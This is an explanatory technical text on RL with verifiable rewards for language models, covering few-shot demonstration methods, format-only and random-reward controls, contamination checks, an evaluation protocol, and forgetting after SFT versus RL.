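SFT alone can overfit almost immediately when it has only 128 demonstrations. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026) observed this in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* and developed FEST, which uses the demonstrations throughout RLVR. They randomly chose 128 solutions from the same 46,000 problems that Limozin and colleagues used, and kept only the answers to the rest. FEST therefore needs few demonstrations, but in this experiment it also had nearly 46,000 answers as labels.

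Each training step has two parts. The model attempts 128 of the answer-only problems eight times each, and GRPO updates it in the usual way. It also attempts the 128 demonstrated problems, and a second loss compares each attempt with the demonstration. This loss comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. For a demonstration y⁺ and the model's own output y⁻, it is

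$$L = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where π_ref is the model before training and β is a constant. Lowering the loss makes the demonstration more likely and the model's own output less likely. The strength of this push is β/(1 + e^z). At the start z is 0 and the strength is β/2. By the time z reaches 3, it has fallen to about a tenth of that. The weight on the demonstrations therefore decays by itself as the model learns them, which is meant to prevent overfitting. That protection matters because the model sees every demonstration 600 times.

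The value of β has to be small because the solutions are long. If the log probability changes by an average of 0.05 per token over a 6,000-token solution, the total change is 300. With β = 0.01, z is 3, but with β = 0.1, z is 30 and the training signal vanishes. Yan and colleagues also vary β according to whether the model solved the problem.

The DPO part produced gradients hundreds of times larger than the GRPO part did, so balancing them took careful tuning. A second version, FEST-GRPO, avoids this by splitting the DPO loss into a weighted SFT loss, which makes the demonstration more likely, and a GRPO loss with negative advantages, which makes the model's own output less likely.

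The experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained for 600 steps and tested on six mathematics benchmarks with eight attempts per problem. ReLIFT, HPT and LUFFY, earlier methods that mix SFT with RLVR, were restricted to the same 128 demonstrations.

| Method | Average accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR on the answer-only problems | 39.8 | 59.7 |
| RLVR on those and the 128 demonstrated problems | 40.6 | 54.8 |
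| ReLIFT | 40.5 | 56.7 |
| HPT | 38.8 | 58.1 |
| LUFFY | 37.9 | 55.9 |
| FEST-DPO | 42.0 | 60.1 |
| FEST-GRPO | 42.4 | 61.1 |

FEST-GRPO gained 2.6 points over RLVR without demonstrations and had the highest pass@8. With two other random sets of 128 demonstrations, it scored 41.3% and 41.2%, so a gain of about 1.5 to 2.5 points is a better estimate. All the FEST runs beat plain RLVR, so the gain is unlikely to be chance alone.

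The choice of β is a bigger concern. For FEST-DPO, Yan and colleagues compared six settings on the test benchmarks and kept the best. Using the same β for every output, either 0.1 or 0.001, gave only 40.2%, hardly better than RLVR. They chose the settings for FEST-GRPO by a rule of thumb, so its result is more convincing.

FEST also did well against methods that used all 46,000 demonstrations. SRFT, which adds the SFT and RLVR losses together, averaged 35.1%. Another method, MIFO, has published scores on four of the benchmarks, where it averaged 38.3% and FEST-GRPO averaged 40.3%. With more than 128 demonstrations (up to 512 in the tests), FEST-DPO came close to HPT trained on the full set. But plain RLVR with a higher learning rate equaled ReLIFT trained on the full set, so these full-set methods are not hard to match. In the 7-billion-parameter comparison by Limozin and colleagues, SFT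 followed by GRPO scored 4.3 points above HPT. FEST hasn't been compared with that sequence, the first alternative most people would try, on either the full set or the 128 demonstrations.

Yan and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. In every run, the model continued to learn from the answer-only problems with GRPO.

| Training on the 128 demonstrated problems | Average accuracy |
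|---|---|
| None | 39.8 |
| SFT with a fixed weight | 37.3 |
| SFT with a decaying weight | 39.9 |
| Only making the model's own outputs less likely, with a decaying weight | 28.8 |
| SFT and making its own outputs less likely, with a decaying weight | 42.4 |

Adding SFT with a fixed weight made the model worse, and gradually reducing the weight removed the harm but brought no improvement. The model improved when training also pushed it away from its own outputs. Without the demonstrations, this training collapsed because the model learned what to avoid but had no examples of what to produce instead.

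### Putting solved examples in the prompt

Demonstrations can also help without serving as training targets. In Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning, the method behind the improved Q programming result, Agashe and colleagues add two solved examples to the start of some training prompts. Half the prompts include them at first, and the share falls steadily to zero by the last step. The examples help the model produce some correct answers early on, and GRPO then makes those answers more likely. The trained model needs no examples in its prompt.

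For each of five kinds of puzzle, they used 20 solved problems with reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For Q, they used 50 verified programs without reasoning and picked examples on the same topic as the training problem. The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-3B. The first two columns show the untrained model's results without and with examples in the prompt.

| Puzzle | Untrained | With examples | GRPO | GRPO with examples during training |
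|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 1.3 | 8.7 | 53.3 | 75.7 |
| Making 24 from four numbers | 4.3 | 6.7 | 48.0 | 60.7 |
| Finding a rule for number sequences | 4.7 | 2.0 | 26.0 | 30.7 |
| Matrix manipulation | 1.3 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Spelling backward | 4.3 | 4.0 | 51.0 | 52.7 |

Llama-3.2-3B also improved on all five, by 1.3 to 8 points. The smallest gains could be chance, since each test had only 100 problems, but the result for sorting words is hard to attribute to chance. On that task, the examples raised the untrained model's success rate from 1.3% to 8.7%. If all the problems were equally hard, the share of groups of eight attempts with both successes and failures would rise from about 10% to 52%.

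How examples affect the untrained model's score does not reliably predict whether the method will work. Examples lowered that score on number sequences, where training with them helped, and raised it on matrices, where the gain from training was small.

The method can also lower scores. With RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others, it raised word sorting from 20.3% to 67.3% but lowered matrix manipulation from 8.7% to 1.7%. Using too many examples also hurt performance on number sequences, where the final score was 23% when every prompt included examples at the start of training and 26% when none did. Agashe and colleagues didn't try SFT on the same 20 examples, so it is unclear whether the examples are best used in the prompt.

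### Turning human solutions into the model's own

Human-written solutions are often short and skip steps, which makes them poor SFT targets for a model that reasons at length. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them as hints instead. The model sees the problem and the first 80% of a human solution, then writes its own solution from the beginning. For the pencil problem, the hint might be "7 × 12 = 84". A verifier checks the answer, and the correct solutions become SFT data for the hard problems, defined as those the model solves less than 25% of the time. After this fine-tuning, the model is trained with DAPO.

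Given 64 attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 68.6% of 4,428 olympiad-level problems without hints and 70.8% with them. The totals are close, but the hints led to correct solutions for about 260 problems that the model had never solved without them. The table shows accuracy in percent after DAPO with 64 rollouts per problem.

| SFT before DAPO | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
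| None | 67.1 | 60.5 | 39.8 | 55.8 |
| The model's own correct solutions | 68.3 | 60.8 | 38.3 | 55.8 |
| Those and solutions written with hints | 70.0 | 61.6 | 40.3 | 57.3 |

SFT on the raw human solutions did much worse, even after DAPO. The hints added 1.5 points on average, which is a small gain on tests of 30 to 100 problems. With 16 rollouts per problem, they helped more, raising the score from 51.2% to 53.7%. Using 64 rollouts per problem without any SFT gave a larger gain still, even though each step had the same total of 8,192 rollouts and so covered fewer problems. If larger groups are feasible, they are probably worth trying before preparing hints.

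### What each method needs

| Method | Worked solutions | Checkable problems | Stronger model | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then GRPO (Limozin and colleagues) | 46,000 | the same 46,000 | DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions | SFT, then 500 GRPO steps |
| FEST (Yan and colleagues) | 128 | about 46,000 | DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions | 4–5 days on two data-center GPUs |
| Examples in the prompt (Agashe and colleagues) | 20 per puzzle, 50 for Q | unlimited puzzles, 542 for Q | GPT-5.2 wrote the reasoning for the puzzles | 500 steps on four workstation GPUs for the puzzles |
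| Human solutions as hints (Wu and colleagues) | one for each hard problem | 4,428 | none | up to 128 attempts per problem, then DAPO |

Only the Q experiment comes close to the accountant's 40 worked solutions and 600 answers. FEST generated about 1.2 million rollouts for a gain of around two points, and nobody has tested it with a few hundred answer-only problems. Putting examples in the prompt is easier to try because it doesn't change the training algorithm. It suits short solutions best, since two 8,000-token solutions would add 16,000 tokens to a prompt.

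If the solutions are long, or the model rarely uses the required format, a short SFT stage is the better first attempt. It takes minutes, and measuring pass@8 on validation problems will show whether it helped before RL training begins. The comparison should also include plain RLVR with a properly tuned learning rate. Yan and colleagues found that raising the rate from 1e-6 to 5e-6 made plain RLVR competitive with most methods that used demonstrations.

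## Checking whether the model learned the task or only the format

A model's score can rise after training even if the model got no better at the task. Suppose that before training, a model finds the right total on 80% of invoices, but 40% of its replies contain an extra sentence that makes the JSON unreadable. If the two problems are unrelated, it scores 48%. Training that only removes the extra sentence raises the score to 80%, although the model reads invoices no better than before.

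A control run can measure how much of the improvement comes from learning the format. It uses the same model, problems and settings, but rewards any readable answer, right or wrong. Any further improvement with the real reward is better evidence that the model learned the task.

### Splitting one gain into parts

Wang and colleagues included such a control in their one-problem study. They trained the model on the sail problem with a reward of 1 whenever the verifier could find a final answer. They also tested the untrained model with the sail problem and the model's own solution in its prompt. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in percent.

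| Version | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Untrained, solved sail problem in the prompt | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Trained on the sail problem, any readable answer rewarded | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Trained on the sail problem, correct answer rewarded | 72.8 | 35.0 |

Format-only training produced 80% of the gain on MATH500 and two thirds of the average gain. Rewarding the correct answer added 7.4 points on MATH500 and 5.8 on average. The two trained versions put their answers in a box about equally often, so boxing can't explain the extra points. Format-only training on all 1,209 problems scored 65.0% on MATH500 and 28.7% on average, almost the same as format-only training on one problem.

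This control makes some of the study's other results less impressive. Of the twelve single problems that worked well, six led to MATH500 scores within two points of the format-only result. Only the other six led to scores clearly above it, at 70.6% or more. Training on the cube-root version of the sail problem gave an average score less than a point higher than format-only training on the full problem.

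### Answers that never arrive

Before training, the model boxed its answer on only 60% of the MATH500 problems. The test program read only boxed answers, so it may have missed many correct ones written elsewhere. To check, Wang and colleagues had a larger language model, QwQ-32B, search the whole output for the right answer.

| Training step | Outputs with a box | Score by the test program | Score by the lenient judge |
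|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6 | 36.0 | 35.8 |
| 20 | 83.6 | 53.8 | 57.2 |
| 60 | 97.4 | 69.8 | 70.6 |
| 500 | 96.6 | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| 1,860 | 94.2 | 74.0 | 74.6 |

The untrained model often gave no answer at all. The lenient judge found no additional correct answers elsewhere in its text, and about 40% of its outputs on MATH500 ended in repetition, which can continue until the output hits the length limit. In one example, the model copied out the question and then wrote "Highlight" over and over. The rate of repetition was about 20% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which may be one reason Llama gained so little from the same training.

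For this model, learning the format largely meant learning to finish its responses. Lenient grading alone wouldn't have exposed the problem, but a better prompt would have, as the solved example shows. The table also offers some evidence that the model improved in another way, since after step 60 the score rose by another 4 points while the share of boxed answers fell slightly.

The solved example helped the 7-billion-parameter model even more, raising its average from 22.4% to 37.4%. RLVR on the same problem raised it to 40.2%, so the prompt alone produced 15.0 of the 17.8 points that RLVR gained. But four standard examples from Qwen's own test software gave an average of 21.7%, slightly worse than no examples. A few-shot baseline (a test with solved examples in the prompt) can be far too low if researchers try only one set of examples.

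### Wrong labels need the same control

RLVR's tolerance of random wrong labels on the 1,209 problems also looks less impressive compared with format-only training, especially in a run where Wang and colleagues made 90% of the labels wrong. The last two columns below are calculated from their averages.

| Wrong labels | Average | Gain over the untrained model | Gain over format-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
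| None | 35.9 | 18.3 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 34.6 | 17.0 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 31.2 | 13.6 | 2.5 |

With 90% wrong labels, the run keeps 74% of its gain over the untrained model but only 35% of its gain over format-only training. The second figure better measures the harm from bad labels, since a model can learn to finish its answers without any labels.

The same comparison helps interpret the results for the two wrong labels on the sail problem. Training with the implausibly large number left the model only a point below the format-only run on MATH500. The entropy bonus probably accounts for most of that score, because training with the bonus alone reached 63.4% after 20 steps. Training with the label 4 did real harm, leaving the model 8 points below the format-only run.

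### Format learning can take fifteen steps

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares a format-only run with an ordinary one. Both trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a large mathematics dataset, with 128 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. The two runs improved equally for about 15 steps, or some 15,000 rollouts, which accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. The format-only run then barely improved through step 100.

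They repeated the comparison on other models. The table gives the average across MATH500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 (another competition test). The last column is the format-only gain divided by the gain from rewarding correct answers.

| Model | Untrained | Format only | Correct answers | Format share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
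| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra mathematical pretraining | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |

The share of the gain that does not depend on correct labels varies too much between models to apply one model's figure to another. It is lower for the Llama and Mathstral models, where correct labels added 5 to 8 points. For the Qwen models, they added only about 2 points, which is within the noise of these tests.

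Xin and colleagues also added a reward for length, which is highest when an output uses half of the allowed tokens and turns negative beyond about 85%. With it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.8%, compared with 53.0% when rewarded for correct answers. More than half of the lead comes from two extra problems on AIME, so it isn't strong evidence that length is a better reward than correctness. But the length reward penalizes runaway repetition, which would explain why it helps a model that often fails to finish.

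The paper reports that every model trained with this combined reward scores over 90% as high as the same model trained with correctness rewards. That percentage is a ratio of final scores, so it includes what the model could do before training. The 72-billion-parameter model already scores 87% as high before this training.

### Training on coin tosses

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, so unlike format rewards, these rewards gave no information about the model's output. Another run rewarded only answers that matched a wrong label, chosen from the model's own common mistakes. Both runs raised the model's MATH500 score by more than 20 points.

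Part of the explanation is the low starting score of 49.4%. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same untrained model with and without its chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. It scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without. Its developers had pretrained it on ordinary text without these markers, so the template was unfamiliar. The last column below compares each trained model with the untrained model's higher score, 72.2%.

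| Reward | MATH500 after training | Change from 49.4 | Change from 72.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.5 | +29.1 | +6.3 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 76.5 | +27.1 | +4.3 |
| Wrong label | 73.5 | +24.1 | +1.3 |
| Random | 70.8 | +21.4 | −1.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 63.2 | +13.8 | −9.0 |

The last column combines two studies, so differences of a point or two mean little. Removing the template improved the model about as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the team behind the random-reward study, reports that an irrelevant prompt added 19.4 points without any training. Only the runs rewarded for correct answers or for the model's own most common answer scored clearly above the better baseline.

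Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found low baselines in most of seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including the random-reward and one-problem studies. They compared the scores reported for models before reinforcement learning with official or standardized ones. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the properly tested original. But a better test procedure might also raise the trained model's score. Checking this means testing both models under both procedures, which requires the trained weights.

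### What random rewards might be amplifying

A poor prompt explains why the score had so much room to improve, but not how random rewards could improve it. The proposed explanations partly answer different questions. One explains how a random reward changes the model in a consistent direction, and the others explain why that direction raises the score.

Over many updates, GRPO's clip makes tokens that were already likely more likely, even when the reward is a coin toss. With a random reward, a token's advantage is as likely to be positive as negative, so the updates should cancel. But once a token's probability has risen by 20%, the clip blocks further increases and still allows decreases, so on average the probability moves back down. Once it has fallen by 20%, the clip blocks further decreases and still allows increases, so on average it moves back up. A token that starts at a probability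 of 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.6 and 0.4. A token that starts at 0.85 can't reach its upper limit of 1.02, because a probability can't exceed 1, so it gets only the upward correction.

If this is right, random rewards should stop helping when the clip is off. Shao and colleagues removed its effect in three ways and saw no reliable improvement in 650 steps, though scores for individual seeds rose or fell by chance. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to the clip in its abstract. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are. It warns that a model with less varied outputs can settle on a poor solution. The clip isn't needed when the reward carries some information. Xin and colleagues turned it off in a run with format and length rewards and still reached 55.0%.

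Wu and colleagues attribute the better answers from likelier tokens to contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pretraining data. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a test released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. Newer models have the same weakness. Qwen3-14B-Base, for example, completed 43.6% of the MATH500 problems.

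This is convincing evidence that the model had seen MATH500, but it doesn't show that memory caused the gains. If memory did cause them, they should be smaller on new problems, and they were. On AIME 2024, format, random and wrong-label rewards each added about 10 points. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

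Wu and colleagues also generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained on 700 of each. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, random rewards were unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. They conclude that this rules out strong mathematical ability as the explanation. That goes too far, because the problems are new but the model is also much weaker at long chains of random arithmetic than at MATH500. If random rewards help only where a model is already strong, they would fail here too.

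*Mirage or Method?* makes roughly that argument, under the name model-task alignment. Its one result that contamination doesn't easily explain is a 26-point gain from random rewards on a test that defines new mathematical symbols, and better formatting could still account for that gain.

Shao and colleagues suggest a more specific version, in which training makes the model use its best existing strategy more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was correct in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

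They tested this by changing the strategy directly. Making the untrained model start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%. When they rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared, but rewarding correct answers still helped without Python. Another model, OLMo2-7B-SFT, used code in 98% of its answers but did better without it. The ordinary format reward lowered its score, while the version that banned Python raised it by 8.9 points, a gain that memorized answers are unlikely to explain.

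*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the cause inside the model and says that particular layers switch it from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include questions that the model previously failed to finish. Choosing questions by whether the model can complete their text would test the theory better.

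| Explanation | What it predicts | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Format and finishing | A good prompt gives most of the gain without training | Try several prompts, with and without the chat template |
| Contamination | The gain shrinks on new problems, even when they are equally difficult and similar in style | Use problems written after the model's release |
| Model-task alignment | Random rewards help on new problems if the model is already good at that kind of task | Compare new problems from tasks where it is strong and weak |
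| A better existing strategy | Prompting for the strategy helps, and banning it removes the gain | Require or forbid the strategy |
| Clipping | Random rewards stop helping without the clip | Turn off the clip and run several seeds |

More than one of these explanations is probably true. Clipping can raise the probability of tokens that are already likely, and for Qwen on MATH500 those tokens may belong to a memorized answer, a Python solution or just a proper ending.

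### A protocol for a small run

Most of these checks need little compute compared with the RLVR run. They use the split suggested earlier of 300 labeled problems into 200 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for the final test.

1. **Find the best untrained baseline.** Try about ten prompts on the validation problems, including one without the chat template if the model is a pretrained one. Try several sets of solved examples as well, some with solutions that the model wrote itself. Use the recommended sampling settings and the same token limit for every model. The best prompt on the validation set becomes the baseline, and the trained model should get the same choice of prompts.

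2. **Score every output twice.** The strict score accepts an answer only in the required place, and the lenient score accepts it anywhere. Someone should read a few dozen of the outputs on which the two disagree, since a lenient judge can mistake an intermediate result for the answer. It also helps to record how many outputs reach the token limit and how many leave the answer blank. An invoice reader that used to leave unclear totals blank may score higher after training because it now guesses, and some of those guesses will be wrong.

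3. **Run a format-only control.** For the invoice reader, this means rewarding any valid record, whatever the total. The run should have the same number of steps available as the main run and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint, although it may stop improving early. If the untrained model already follows the format nearly every time, this control has little to teach it. Training with the labels shuffled among the problems is then more informative, because any gain that remains can't come from correct labels. With a Qwen model, a random-reward run is worth adding.

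4. **Train an SFT model on the same labels.** It should get as much tuning as the RLVR model, with at least a few learning rates and checkpoints, since poor settings accounted for most of RLVR's lead in the flower and car experiments. If there are worked solutions, both methods should have access to them, for instance by giving RLVR a short SFT stage first. SFT also teaches format, so it needs a control of its own. One option is to fine-tune the model on its own well-formatted outputs without checking whether they are right.

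5. **Keep the test problems out of every decision.** The validation set chooses the prompt, settings and checkpoint, and the test set gives one final score for each method.

6. **Test on problems that the model can't have seen.** A private set of invoices is unlikely to be in the pretraining data, but near-copies can still end up in both the training and test sets, such as two monthly bills from one supplier. For public benchmarks, showing the model the first 60% of each problem is a quick test for leaks, although a model that can't complete the text may still have seen it. Problems written after the model's release are safer. Difficulty matters too. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, in *MATH-Beyond*, point out that existing untrained models solve nearly all of MATH500 and AIME 2024 if they get enough attempts, for example 1,024. Those tests therefore can't show much about whether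 training added new ability.

7. **Repeat the runs with different seeds.** Three seeds each for the main run and the format-only control are a reasonable minimum. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 1.2 points. A second model family is also worth trying when the claim is about a method rather than one product, because Shao and colleagues found that one-problem training often failed to help models other than Qwen.

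More seeds don't make up for a small test set. Suppose that, on a test set of 50 problems, the main model solves 10 that the format-only model gets wrong, and the format-only model solves 4 that the main model gets wrong. The main model leads by 12 points, with a standard error of about 7. With 200 test problems and the same proportions, the standard error would be under 4 points. A team that can label another 150 problems may learn more by adding them to the test set than to the training set, at least until it knows whether the training works.

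## Performance outside the training task

Two models trained to read invoices can both score 90% on a company's test set and still behave differently on other invoices and other tasks. One may find the line labeled "total", while the other copies the last number on the page, which fails when a supplier prints its bank details at the bottom. One may still write a decent email, while the other answers every request with a JSON record. These differences don't show up on a test set from the same source as the training data.

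The two differences need separate tests. Transfer is how well a model handles changed versions of its task, and forgetting is the loss of abilities that have nothing to do with the task. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, report two numbers for each trained model. The gain is the rise in accuracy on the training task. The drop is the average fall in accuracy on M other tasks:

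$$\text{drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(a_j^{\text{before}} - a_j^{\text{after}}\big)$$

The average score can hide a serious loss on one test. If a model gets 18 points worse at refusing harmful requests and 2 points better on each of nine other tests, its average does not change.

### Changing the rules after training

The best-known evidence on transfer comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In the card game, the model gets four cards and must make 24 from their values, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated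 the current rule.

The researchers trained every model with a round of SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning (PPO), using equal computation. The table gives results under the new rules, as the percentage of card games solved and the percentage of individual navigation steps that were correct.

| Task | After the first SFT | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
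| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning also did better when only the pictures changed. Training on black cards with reinforcement learning raised accuracy on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while training with SFT lowered it to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, the reinforcement learning model completed 14 of 18 test routes in cities around the world. The SFT model completed two, only one fewer than the starting model.

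Without the first round of SFT, every reinforcement learning run on the text card game failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers that the verifier couldn't parse. Too much SFT was also a problem, because reinforcement learning couldn't restore the lost ability of a model so overfitted that it got under 1% of steps right with the new directions.

The experiment gave the reinforcement learning model one advantage, because it practiced revising its answers after feedback from the verifier, which the test also allowed, while the SFT model saw only correct first answers. This practice improved results on the text card game, where reinforcement learning gained 6.0 points under the new rule with ten attempts per problem and only 0.5 with one. But when Chu and colleagues added mistakes and verifier messages to the SFT data, SFT still made the model worse under the new rule.

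In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute SFT's poor generalization to fixed prompts. If every example says that a king counts as 10, the model can write 10 without reading the rule. Varying the instructions during training let SFT models follow new ones, and adding step-by-step reasoning helped with harder problems. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning. Fixed prompts can't be the whole explanation, since the reinforcement learning model also saw only one rule and still improved under the other. But prompts are easy to vary. In an invoice dataset, for example, some can ask for the total with tax and others for the total without it.

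Performance outside the training task also depends on when SFT stops. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) compares a Llama model at its best checkpoint during SFT, at the end of SFT, and after reinforcement learning. At these three points, the model scored 44, 32 and 44 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 81, 62 and 69 on CommonsenseQA. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost performance but rarely beat the best SFT checkpoint. Finding that checkpoint requires a validation set with changed versions of the task, because accuracy on the original version may keep rising after it.

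### How far training moves the model

The usual explanation for RLVR's advantage is that it only shifts probability among answers the model already gives, while SFT trains the model to imitate text from another source, even when that text is very different from what the model would write.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure how far a model has moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original:

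$$\text{drift} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here π₀ is the model before training, π is the model after it, and the prompts x come from the new task. The drift is zero if training changes nothing, and large if the trained model rarely gives answers that the original often gave. (The penalty in the GRPO formula has the two models the other way round.)

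Suppose a model looks at a handwritten 4 and only has to get odd or even right, so that any even digit counts as correct. Before training, it answers "4" half the time, "0" 30% of the time and "7" 20% of the time. Two trained versions are both right 99% of the time:

| | "4" | "0" | "7" | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| Keeps its old preference among right answers | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1% | 0.43 |
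| Learns to label every even digit "0" | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.20 |

RLVR tends to produce the first version, because it rewards "4" and "0" equally. SFT produces whichever version the labels describe.

Shenfeld and colleagues took a small network that had learned to recognize both digits and clothing, fine-tuned it on odd and even digits, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on drift alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used, while the size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%. They also calculated the correct labels that would move the model least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is the strongest part of their case because it shows that SFT can preserve other abilities if it has the right targets.

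They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. As reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed, while SFT lowered them. Drift explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, less than in the small network. SFT caused the most forgetting when the training task was mathematics, where the demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1, whose long solutions probably look very different from the small model's own.

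Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways: it trains on the model's own answers, and it makes wrong answers less likely. The researchers tested these differences separately on the chemistry task. Models trained only on their own correct answers forgot roughly as little as models trained with GRPO. Models trained with another model's wrong answers as negative examples forgot roughly as much as models trained with SFT. The source of the answers therefore seems to affect forgetting more than the penalty for wrong ones.

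### What SFT can cost elsewhere

Chen and colleagues found large losses with bigger models. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the Countdown number puzzle, then tested it on the other tasks, mathematics and two safety tests. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell gives the gain, then the drop, in percentage points.

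| Training task | Llama 8B, SFT | Llama 8B, GRPO | Qwen 7B, SFT | Qwen 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model doesn't explain the difference in forgetting. Models trained without the penalty forgot about as little as those trained with it, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Chen and colleagues also report that drift did not always predict forgetting, so low drift doesn't guarantee that a model has forgotten little.

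In their work on checklist rewards, Dash and colleagues compared the methods on 56,339 instruction-following prompts that contained no mathematics. A 120-billion-parameter model wrote the answers for SFT. During reinforcement learning, a 20-billion-parameter model judged each answer against a checklist. They also ran reinforcement learning with a rule-based checker, which is RLVR in the usual sense.

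| Training | IFEval | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 87.6 | 35.7 |
| SFT | 81.9 | 83.6 | 31.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, checklist | 84.2 | 89.6 | 39.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, rules | 88.9 | 87.8 | 36.8 |

SFT lowered both mathematics scores by about 4 points, which is only about one problem out of 30 on AIME but about 20 out of 500 on MATH500. RLVR, which used the rule-based checker, hardly changed the scores, so its clearest result is that it did no harm. Dash and colleagues tried several learning rates for reinforcement learning, but they don't give the SFT learning rate in their account of the comparison.

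### Learning rate and data

The learning rate may determine how much SFT harms performance on other tasks. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated the case in which SFT on MMLU had lowered the Llama model's performance elsewhere by 38.5 points. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's gain on MMLU and lost essentially nothing on the other tests. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B trained with gentler settings scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more on the old ones, so choosing settings by the new task alone would have led to a greater loss on the old tasks.

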